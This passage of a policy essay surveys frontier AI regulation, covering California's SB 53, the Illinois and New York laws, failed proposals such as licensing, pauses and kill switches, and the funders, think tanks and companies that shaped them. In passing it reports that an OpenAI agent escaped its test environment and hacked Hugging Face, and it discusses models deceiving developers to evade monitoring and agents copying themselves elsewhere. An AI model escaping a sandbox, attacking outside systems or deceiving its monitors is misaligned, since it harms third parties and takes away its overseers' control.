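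| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| First state report on incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

Illinois will therefore ask large developers in 2027 for summaries of risk assessments made under their frameworks, a year before it requires the frameworks themselves. The companies will already have frameworks because California requires them. In December 2026, only California's framework and incident duties are in force, so any account of what these laws have achieved has to be based on the first eleven months of California's law.

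### What California's law has produced

The clearest result so far is a new kind of document, a safety framework written to comply with the law. In December 2025 Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. Two months later it dropped the pause commitment from the voluntary policy. SB 53 would not have prevented this change even in the compliance framework, because a company that materially modifies its framework only has to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

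Although the voluntary policy is separate, SB 53 still limits what a company can say in it. The law forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that secretly abandoned a promise but left it on its website would be taking a legal risk, which gives it a reason to withdraw the promise openly.

In an early dispute over compliance, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the group argued that this rating required safeguards, under the company's framework, against the model acting on harmful aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously over long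 periods. The dispute, which *Fortune* reported, was about how to interpret a sentence OpenAI itself had written, and only the attorney general can take such a question to court.

Incident reports are harder to assess because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law, so the public cannot see them. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised, combined information from these reports, and the attorney general will do the same for whistleblower reports.

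The definition of a reportable incident may also leave out events that the law's supporters would want to know about. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is injured, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. When an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment in the summer of 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, nobody was physically hurt, so whether the company had to report it to California depends on whether the agent deceived OpenAI and how "materially" is interpreted. New York's June 2025 text would have fit such a case much better, because it covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, as long as the event gave clear evidence of increased risk.

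California is still working out how to apply SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says the open choices are which companies the policies should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It describes the law as a way of gathering evidence, in which companies design their own protections and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. It calls the law a critical first step that needs stronger evaluation and better incident reporting. This assessment is not neutral, since Cuéllar co-wrote both reports.

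Checking compliance is the weaker part of that arrangement, because SB 53 gives the state summaries, incident reports and the power to sue, but no right to inspect a model or send in an auditor. Officials will mostly depend on whistleblowers, outside researchers and company disclosures.

### Do the laws change anything?

One view is that the states have only written existing company practice into law. The California and New York legislatures partly agreed, both finding that major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice. The laws set no safety standard, require no particular test and let each company choose and revise its thresholds. Companies that already had a framework could meet much of the requirement by reorganising it.

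According to the same findings, legislation was needed because disclosure was inconsistent and insufficient. Before 2026 a company could publish nothing, as some Seoul signatories did, or ignore what it had published. A large developer now risks a penalty for either. It must also disclose information that few companies volunteered, such as regular summaries of the dangers of models used only inside the company. Employees who work on these risks gained specific protection from retaliation.

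Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois law to federal securities law, which requires companies to disclose what buyers need to judge a share rather than having officials judge it. Disclosure could change AI companies' conduct if insurers, business customers or people suing over harm use safety frameworks the way investors, auditors and lawyers use published accounts. California's law leaves existing liability in place, so a plaintiff might use a company's failure to follow its framework as evidence of negligence. No large effect has appeared so far. The comparison is also limited because investors can refuse to buy a company's shares, while the people at risk from a catastrophic misuse of its model may have no dealings with it.

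Penalties may also weaken companies' commitments. If a company can be fined for breaking a promise but not for leaving it out, its lawyers will advise it to promise less. Anthropic's two documents and OpenAI's argument over wording are consistent with that, but they are weak evidence. Anthropic attributed its retreat from the pause to competition, and OpenAI had loosened its framework before SB 53 passed. Comparing frameworks over the next few years would show whether the commitments are getting vaguer.

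Illinois's audits will not remove this incentive, because auditors check companies against commitments the companies chose themselves. New York's office could do a little more, since it can write rules about what companies must report. A state would have to enact something like the release ban that Newsom vetoed and Hochul negotiated away to require a minimum level of safety, or a pause.

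## Which safety proposals did not become law?

The state laws include only some of the measures that safety researchers, and for a while some AI companies, asked governments to adopt. Five other proposals had serious backers: licences for developers, a pause or cap on training, a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, special liability for catastrophic harm, and checks on cloud computing customers. No legislature in the United States or the EU has enacted any of them in the form their backers wanted.

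### Licences

Under a licensing system, a company needs a public body's permission before it trains or releases a powerful model. Hibbard suggested this in 2003, but Congress first gave it serious attention at a hearing on 16 May 2023. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain level of capability. In person he went further and made a new licensing agency his "number one" recommendation, according to giga.law's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*. According to Pillsbury, four senators from both parties, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, supported a federal AI agency at the hearing.

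Later that month Microsoft published a blueprint that worked out the details. A developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, look for dangerous capabilities, and have its own staff and outsiders test the model before release. Data centres would need licences too, and the most capable models could run only in licensed ones. The regulator would start with a compute threshold and later replace it with a capability test, because Microsoft expected better algorithms to make compute an unreliable guide to what a model could do.

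Critics saw two problems with licensing. GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* pointed out that Microsoft had nearly 350 employees working on governance, so a licence that it could easily obtain might keep smaller rivals out. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* argued that the proposal was not ready. Officials granting licences would need a reliable way to tell safe models from dangerous ones, and nobody had one in 2023.

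Senators Blumenthal and Hawley put licensing first in the framework they announced in September 2023. An independent body would issue the licences and could audit applicants. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of the year. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the framework as a proposal that never took effect.

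By then the proposal was losing Altman, its best-known supporter. At a Senate hearing on 8 May 2025, he said that requiring companies to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*. Giga.law describes him as rejecting government approval, a requirement closer to the one he had recommended two years earlier. Asked whether NIST should set standards, he answered, "I don't think we need it." Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) reports that all four executives at the hearing, including Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, pressed for minimal regulation. The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and adapting to the political mood. Trump had taken office in the meantime, and the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, opened the hearing by attacking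 European-style rules.

### A pause or a cap

The signers of the March 2023 letter wanted a six-month pause, and some campaigners soon asked for something more permanent. In October 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a worldwide cap on the compute used to train a model. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it.

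A cap is easy to define because it can use the same FLOP count as the reporting laws, but it is much harder to enforce. If one country adopts a cap alone, its companies lose ground to foreign rivals. If many countries adopt it, they need the kind of inspectors Shavit described. Opponents of a temporary pause also argue that companies would keep buying chips during it and then start a much larger training run.

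No government adopted either version in the two years after the letter. Biden's order tracked large training runs, which the signers had also requested, but did not limit them.

### Liability

People harmed by an AI system can already sue for negligence in most places. But ordinary lawsuits deter catastrophes poorly, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and any damage beyond that amount costs it nothing extra. In 2024, the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases where an AI system had come close to causing a catastrophe, so that the company would pay for the risk it had taken. Developers would also have to carry insurance.

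An early proposal for AI liability came from Scherer, who suggested in 2016 that the makers of uncertified systems be strictly liable. Under Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, people could have sued AI companies directly over breaches of privacy, civil rights violations and other harms, according to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*. The senators also wanted to make clear that AI companies could not rely on Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Most of this concerned harms that were already happening, whereas SB 1047's duty of reasonable care was aimed at catastrophes. That duty failed with the rest of the bill.

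The European Commission also dropped a rule specific to AI, the AI Liability Directive it had proposed in 2022, which would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system had caused their injury. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU did revise its general rules on defective products, which cover software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims will not have to prove that the maker was careless, but the rules do not ensure full compensation when the damage is more than the maker can pay.

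### Customer checks

Banks have to verify who their customers are and report suspicious transactions, a practice called "know your customer". If cloud companies did the same, a government could find out who is renting enough chips to train a frontier model. In January 2021, in the last days of his first term, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules for verifying the identity of cloud companies' foreign customers. He was worried about hackers who rented American servers.

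Microsoft adapted the idea to AI in its 2023 blueprint. Cloud companies would check customers in sensitive cases and might report any use of computing that looked like a large training run. As one of the largest cloud companies, Microsoft would have had to do this checking itself. Biden's order then required reports on foreign customers who trained large models. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office.

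SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to carry out checks, but its successors in California and elsewhere dropped that requirement. CSIS reports that EU legislators, even those who wanted the strictest rules, never seriously considered duties for computing providers.

### Shutdown

Microsoft's 2023 blueprint also called for "safety brakes" on AI systems that control critical infrastructure such as power grids, comparing them to the brakes that stop a lift from falling if its cable is cut. The AI system would have to be able to switch itself off if it behaved unexpectedly, and the data centre would provide a second way to stop it. Microsoft anticipated the objection that a clever system might get around its brakes, and replied that the Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 and Claude and found that neither could escape human control. Those tests did not show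 whether later models could.

SB 1047 extended the shutdown idea from power grids to every covered model. CSIS calls the shutdown clause one of the bill's most controversial provisions and notes that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains one. In early 2026, the proposal seemed to have no chance of becoming law.

### Back after the incidents of 2026

The incidents of that summer revived it. On 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or stop them, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The secretary of homeland security could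 order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

*AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes a bill with penalties of up to $2 million a day for a developer without a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for one that ignores a shutdown order. The government's cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

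John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, offered a milder version, the AI Emergency Button Act, in which the company would decide when to use the switch. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which works only if no senator objects. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy refused because another study would cause more delay.

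Despite that headline, only one senator blocked the bill, and nobody knows how a full vote would have gone. Kennedy himself told Fox News there was "no appetite in my caucus" for regulating AI (report carried by WFMD, *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'*, 2026). Paul's worry about breadth is reasonable, but a bill could address it by covering only frontier developers, as the state laws do. A harder problem is that a kill switch helps only after someone notices that a model is misbehaving.

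The idea of government approval before release returned indirectly, through talks with officials and voluntary review. In June 2026 Altman was still urging Congress to reject such approval and to fund testing by the Commerce Department (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, 2026). A month later he said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with officials before the wide release of GPT-5.6, but did not say what they were (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*, 2026). He also called the government's voluntary review of the Astra model a "productive process" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

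By September OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory rules. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the company's requests. Such a gate would delay a release until test results were available. If an official decided whether the model had passed, the gate would be close to the licence that Altman proposed in 2023 and rejected in 2025. Senators were negotiating a draft bill that would go about as far. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would let the government stop unsafe models and place a duty of care on AI companies, which would bring back liability. The draft would also override state AI laws.

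Some heads of the leading laboratories now support slowing down. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry must do so. *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Altman agreed the same day and that Musk added his support. Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban superintelligence, but senators of both parties expected no action on it. In early December Amodei again asked the federal government to impose his proposed rules on every frontier company. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. His request fits Anthropic's argument in February against pausing on its own.

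Campaigners have also asked the courts for limits that legislators have declined to enact. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. Those laws were not written for this purpose, so the plaintiffs have to persuade a judge that they can be used to stop AI development.

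Customer checks have come back mainly as trade policy. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Data centre owners therefore need to know who their large customers are. But the rule is meant to limit China's access to computing, so an American customer could still train a dangerous model without anyone checking.

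### Why some passed and others failed

The table compares the five proposals with three that became law. The ratings are rough.

| Proposal | Result | Cost to companies | Existing practice in 2023–24 | Ease of measurement | New agency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Law in three states | Low | Yes, at leading companies | Easy | No |
| Incident reports | Law in three states and the EU | Low | Partly | Fairly easy | No |
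| Yearly audit | Law in Illinois, from 2028 | Moderate | Rare | Fairly easy | No |
| Developer licence | Proposed only | High | No | Hard | Yes |
| Pause or cap | Proposed only | Very high | No | Easy for a compute cap | Probably, with inspectors |
| Shutdown duty | Vetoed in California, stalled in Congress | Low for models on a company's own servers | Partly | Fairly easy | No |
| Catastrophe liability | Vetoed in California | Unknown, possibly enormous | No | Hard, and only after harm | No |
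| Customer checks | Vetoed in California, unfinished federal rule | Moderate | Partly | Easy | No |

Cost explains these failures better than ease of measurement or the need for a new agency, especially for licences, a pause and liability. Those three could have delayed a valuable product or made its maker pay a very large sum, while the state laws that passed do neither. Ease of measurement explains little, because a compute cap and customer checks are among the easiest proposals to measure and both failed. The need for a new agency also explains little, because three of the five failed proposals could have used existing courts and departments, while New York created a new office and the EU created its AI Office.

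Several of these proposals failed together. SB 1047 contained a shutdown duty, a duty of care, customer checks and audits, and Newsom's veto stopped all four. In his veto message, he criticised the bill's focus on large models but did not single out the shutdown duty or the customer checks, so those two might have become law in a smaller bill.

CSIS's simpler explanation is that strict bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This describes the safety frameworks well. It also fits the companies' influence on the drafting, since audits disappeared from the California and New York bills amid industry opposition. But companies had adopted safety frameworks partly in response to governments. The White House asked for promises in 2023, and the British and South Korean governments used their summits to get companies to write frameworks.

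Illinois's audit rule is the best counterexample. Leading developers let outsiders test some models, but an independent yearly check on whether a company followed its own policy was not standard practice. Illinois passed the requirement anyway, by large margins. Legislators had softened it partly to satisfy Anthropic, which suggests that a rule's passage depends on whether some powerful companies will tolerate it, even if none follows it yet. OpenAI's position also supports this. In September, two months after Illinois's governor signed the law, OpenAI endorsed a measure that would require outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The Illinois rule is a mild counterexample, though, because the auditor checks the company against a policy the company wrote.

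The shutdown duty is also a problem for CSIS's explanation, because it failed twice even though it would have required little of large developers. Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer in June 2026, so a large developer can already withdraw a model that runs on servers it controls. Stopping an agent that has copied itself elsewhere would be much harder, and no company has shown that it can do so.

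## Who carried the ideas into law?

Opposition from companies helps to explain why some proposals failed. Observers have credited, or blamed, several overlapping groups for writing the ones that passed and putting them in front of lawmakers: a network of grants and fellowships, the campaign groups behind the California bills, the AI companies, and a set of experts who advised one government after another. Jason Matheny, who appears in most accounts, founded a research centre with a philanthropist's money, worked in the White House, then ran a think tank and for a few months sat on a trust that helps to oversee Anthropic.

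### Grants and fellowships

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly gives away money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has paid for much of the work on catastrophic AI risk, including a large part of GovAI's. Its biggest early beneficiary in Washington was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny founded at Georgetown University in 2019. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of the center's funding.

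Matheny joined Biden's White House in March 2021 and brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the federal government reimbursed it every month, so the donor was not paying him while he served. The newspaper obtained records of this arrangement under the Freedom of Information Act. Buchanan helped design the limits on chip exports to China and by 2023 was the White House's special adviser on AI. He told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

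The other channel was the Horizon Institute for Public Service. It trains people with technical backgrounds and places them for one or two years in Senate offices, federal departments and think tanks, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.9 million to start. Tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show $6.45 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022 and $11.8 million from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, in 2023. The community foundation passes on money for other donors, so its $6.45 million may include Open Philanthropy's $2.9 million.

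In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) names the offices. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators helping Schumer with AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay such salaries.

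Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the foundation was separate from Horizon and had no say in choosing, training or placing fellows. Horizon says it takes no policy positions and that the host office decides what a fellow does. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts placements in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, and quotes a person close to Horizon who says some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism. The movement does see the programme as one of its routes into government, since an effective altruism website lists it under global catastrophic risks in the entry *2026 Horizon Fellowship*.

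The fellows' placements are well documented, but their effect on any text is inferred. Their influence isn't needed to explain why Blumenthal's September 2023 framework put licensing first, because Altman had recommended a licensing agency to Blumenthal's subcommittee four months earlier. Any donors who hoped the fellows would produce strict rules in the Senate got very little. The roadmap that Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published in May 2024 asked for $32 billion a year for AI research and recommended neither licences nor a compute threshold.

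### RAND and the executive order

RAND's part in Biden's order of October 2023 is the strongest evidence for the network. Matheny took over RAND in July 2022, directly from the White House, according to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) that he supplied for a congressional hearing. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at his discretion, and he put it into a training programme in technology policy and a research fund meant to inform policymakers. Open Philanthropy gave another $10.5 million in October 2023 (*RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*), the month of the order, so only the first gift can have paid for much work on it. Four later gifts, the last recorded in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*, brought the total to $32 million.

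On 19 September 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked in the same intelligence research agency and White House offices as Matheny, testified to a Senate subcommittee. The other two witnesses came from CSIS and CSET (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-136*, 2023). Matheny was running RAND and had founded CSET. Alstott's testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), made six recommendations. Biden signed his order less than six weeks later.

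| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Owners of large clusters, such as those with over 10,000 advanced chips, report them, secure them and check who runs very large computations | Owners report clusters above 10^20 operations per second; cloud companies would report some foreign customers |
| Developers protect models from theft, perhaps from 10^26 operations upwards | Developers above 10^26 operations report how they protect their models |
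| Independent assessors review frontier models before, during and after training, and unsafe models could wait | Developers report their own test results, and no official can delay a release |
| A safe harbour lets companies and agencies share safety problems | Nothing equivalent for AI developers |
| Sellers of synthetic genes and gene-making machines check their customers | Federally funded researchers buy from sellers who follow a screening scheme, which includes customers |
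| Sellers screen ordered genetic material above a threshold, such as 50 base pairs | The same scheme covers the material, but the order sets no length |

Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, compared Alstott's recommendations with the order in a letter to Matheny and wrote that the order "captures all six" (Senate Commerce Committee (2024)). The order covers the subjects of five. Alstott wanted security duties and an assessment that could hold a model back, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, but the order required only reports on both. At the H100's rating of about 10^15 operations per second per chip, his example of a large cluster would perform about 10^19 operations per second, a tenth of the order's threshold for clusters.

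The shared figure of 10^26 is stronger evidence of a link. Alstott described it as "several times larger than any AI system made before", which is a likely reason for the order to set its threshold there, though RAND may have taken the figure from Anderljung and colleagues.

Matheny told a staff meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week". *Politico* later reported that Alstott and others at RAND had supplied substantial written drafts, mainly for Section 4, which contains the reporting duties. Cruz said a RAND spokesperson had described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order. These statements could all be true, because RAND could have sent drafts that Matheny, its president, did not write. Neither RAND nor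 the White House has published the drafts, so outsiders cannot tell which sentences from them are in the final order.

RAND was one of several groups offering officials much the same proposals. In July 2023 the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, responded to a White House request for advice by proposing that the government track data centres able to train frontier models, set minimum cybersecurity standards for them and require checks on their heavy users (CNAS (2023)). This covered nearly all of Alstott's first recommendation, made two months earlier. The order also shares a phrase with Anderljung and colleagues' paper. Because the groups' proposals were so similar and Open Philanthropy had funded most of them, it is more plausible that the network as a whole had an effect, but harder to tell how much RAND itself mattered.

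### The campaign groups

In California an outside organisation can "sponsor" a bill, which means it brings the idea to a legislator, often helps draft the bill and then campaigns for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the nonprofit that released the extinction statement. Open Philanthropy had given that nonprofit millions of dollars. Another was Encode Justice, later called Encode, which began as a student campaign against biased algorithms. The third, Economic Security Project Action, works on income and corporate power and was mainly interested in CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers that the bill would have started.

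SB 53 kept two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode and Economic Security Project Action (through its California branch), and replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund with the Secure AI Project, a newer policy group. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer, worked on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and on SB 53 for Encode. There was continuity between the bills partly because Calvin worked on both and Scott Wiener wrote both. Both bills also planned a computing cluster for research, which suited Economic Security Project Action, whose work had little to do with catastrophic risk.

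The sponsorship is on the public record, so the campaign groups have a stronger claim to have shaped the California laws than any donor or fellow has to have shaped a federal text. But they did not get everything they wanted. The sponsors of SB 1047 lost their strictest provisions when Newsom vetoed the bill, and the sponsors of SB 53 lost the audit requirement before the final vote. Legislators also mattered. Wiener had published an outline, SB 294, in September 2023, and he chose to try again after the veto.

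The groups were heard in Washington but did not get a law. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee on 25 July 2023, alongside Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Schumer invited others to his closed "AI Insight Forums" that autumn. Max Tegmark gave a statement for the Future of Life Institute (*Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*), and Malo Bourgon gave one for MIRI (*Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*). Seven years earlier, MIRI had advised the White House against broad regulation.

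The Future of Life Institute has since given Congress a fairly complete list of demands, and states have enacted parts of it. The institute wanted several thresholds for extra scrutiny, including training compute, but three states made training compute their only technical test. It also wanted better protection for whistleblowers, which California and Illinois enacted. Neither the central federal authority it wanted for advanced AI nor strict liability for developers exists. Strict liability would put developers' work in the same legal class as storing explosives.

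### The companies

The leading companies asked for regulation in general terms in 2023, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. In a letter of 21 August 2024, OpenAI argued that rules on national security belonged to the federal government. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill.

In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if legislators dropped the new state regulator and mostly limited the state to seeking penalties after harm had occurred. The August amendments did much of this, and Wiener acknowledged that they answered the company's concerns. This is the best-documented case of a company changing the text of a frontier bill, and the changes weakened the bill. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it.

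Anthropic then published its own proposal, a transparency framework, on 7 July 2025. CSIS notes that the company offered it to legislators at federal, state or international level while the main state bills were under discussion. Two days later Wiener added the duty to publish safety frameworks to SB 53, which until then had dealt with whistleblowers and CalCompute. The dates are too close for one text to have produced the other, and Newsom's academics had already recommended disclosure in June. The revenue test is more likely to have been borrowed. Anthropic had suggested limiting the rules to companies above a revenue threshold, for example $100 million a year, and the September version of SB 53 set the threshold at $500 million. But revenue tests are common in Californian law, and no drafter has named a source.

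SB 53 went further than Anthropic's proposal in at least one respect, by requiring large developers to describe their security measures, such as protection for model weights. CSIS found that Anthropic's proposal was the only one of nine frameworks without such measures, and called the omission surprising. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code or a testing agreement with a federal agency. The final law goes only a little way towards that, by letting the state accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reports in place of its own.

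Companies have since spent much larger sums on elections. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft were already spending heavily on federal lobbying, with a combined total of nearly $69 million in 2022, according to Lazzaro. Google gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and its co-founder Sergey Brin gave over $400,000 to the Republican National Committee in May 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government.

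Groups trying to shape AI law now also use super PACs, political action committees that can raise and spend unlimited money if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favours a light national standard over state laws and said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, almost four times the total of Open Philanthropy's six gifts to RAND. In November 2025 it chose its first target, Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the Assembly and was running for Congress. Meta set aside $65 million for state races. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who want AI safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First's advocacy arm $20 million in February 2026.

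This money came too late to shape SB 1047 or most of SB 53. It may have mattered in New York, where Hochul was cutting down the RAISE Act in the weeks after the attack on Bores began, but she had other reasons and nobody has shown a connection.

At the federal level, personal access may count for more. Trump called off the signing of his AI order in May 2026, and Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, had played a key part in persuading him. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* took the result as proof that accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, still had more influence. The lobbying visibly delayed the order by nearly two weeks, but the text hardly changed, so the important concession, that testing would be voluntary, probably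 came earlier.

### Did the rules serve the big companies?

Some critics argue that talk of catastrophe serves the leading AI companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made this argument to *Politico* in 2023. Only a few rich and well-regarded firms could cope with licensing, so it would entrench them, and these were the firms in Open Philanthropy's circle (The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*). Cruz argued in 2024 that the order protected established companies in the same way. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight objected to the fellowships, calling it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has a stake.

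Several of the personal and financial links are real. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. His stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million when he moved it to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Matheny was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses part of the company's board, while RAND was advising on the order. He left in December 2023, though Cruz's letter nine months later still listed him as a member. Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the companies' "charitable arm". It is funded by Moskovitz and Tuna, and the AI companies do not control it.

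Most of the evidence suggests that these links did not produce rules that favour the companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, which exempted cheaper models, though they should have welcomed it if they wanted regulation to burden smaller rivals. The state laws that passed put their main duties on companies with large revenues, which gives start-ups a small advantage over Anthropic. Licensing, the proposal Raji had in mind, would fit her argument much better, but no American legislature has adopted it. Donors also tend to fund people who already agree with them, and Matheny and Buchanan had worked on technology and security before Anthropic existed.

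The record better fits a different kind of capture, in which companies had the expertise and access to remove provisions they disliked, as Anthropic did with SB 1047. The milder laws that remain suit the industry, whether or not anyone planned it.

The campaign groups faced a similar charge. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, and opponents of SB 1047 pointed out that the bill's audit clause could bring the company customers. Hendrycks gave up his stake in July 2024, while the bill was before the Assembly.

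### The same experts in Brussels and Sacramento

One explanation for the close resemblance between EU and American rules on frontier AI is that Europe exported its law. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's habit of setting rules for the rest of the world, either because global companies follow the rules of the strictest large market everywhere or because other governments copy EU statutes. CSIS instead describes coevolution, in which the texts developed together between the autumn of 2023 and 2025 because the same companies, academics and campaign groups, some of them with the same donors, worked on all of them.

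CSIS gives two examples. Bengio publicly supported SB 1047. The day after Newsom vetoed the bill, the Commission appointed him to chair a working group on the EU's Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, vice-chaired the code's working group on transparency and co-wrote the report that Newsom's academics produced.

CSIS leaves out other cases. Markus Anderljung, the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was a vice-chair of the working group that wrote the code's rules on company governance. Marta Ziosi, vice-chair of the group on risk assessment, also co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment's guide to putting SB 53 into practice. Matheny sits on an expert group on AI futures at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries (*Jason Matheny*).

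American lawmakers probably did not simply import these ideas from Brussels. Biden's order set a compute threshold before the EU had one, and SB 1047's shutdown duty and customer checks cannot have come from the AI Act, which has neither. The best evidence of EU influence is the foundation model definition that US states share with the European Parliament's abandoned 2023 text, but the states were borrowing wording that had never been in force.

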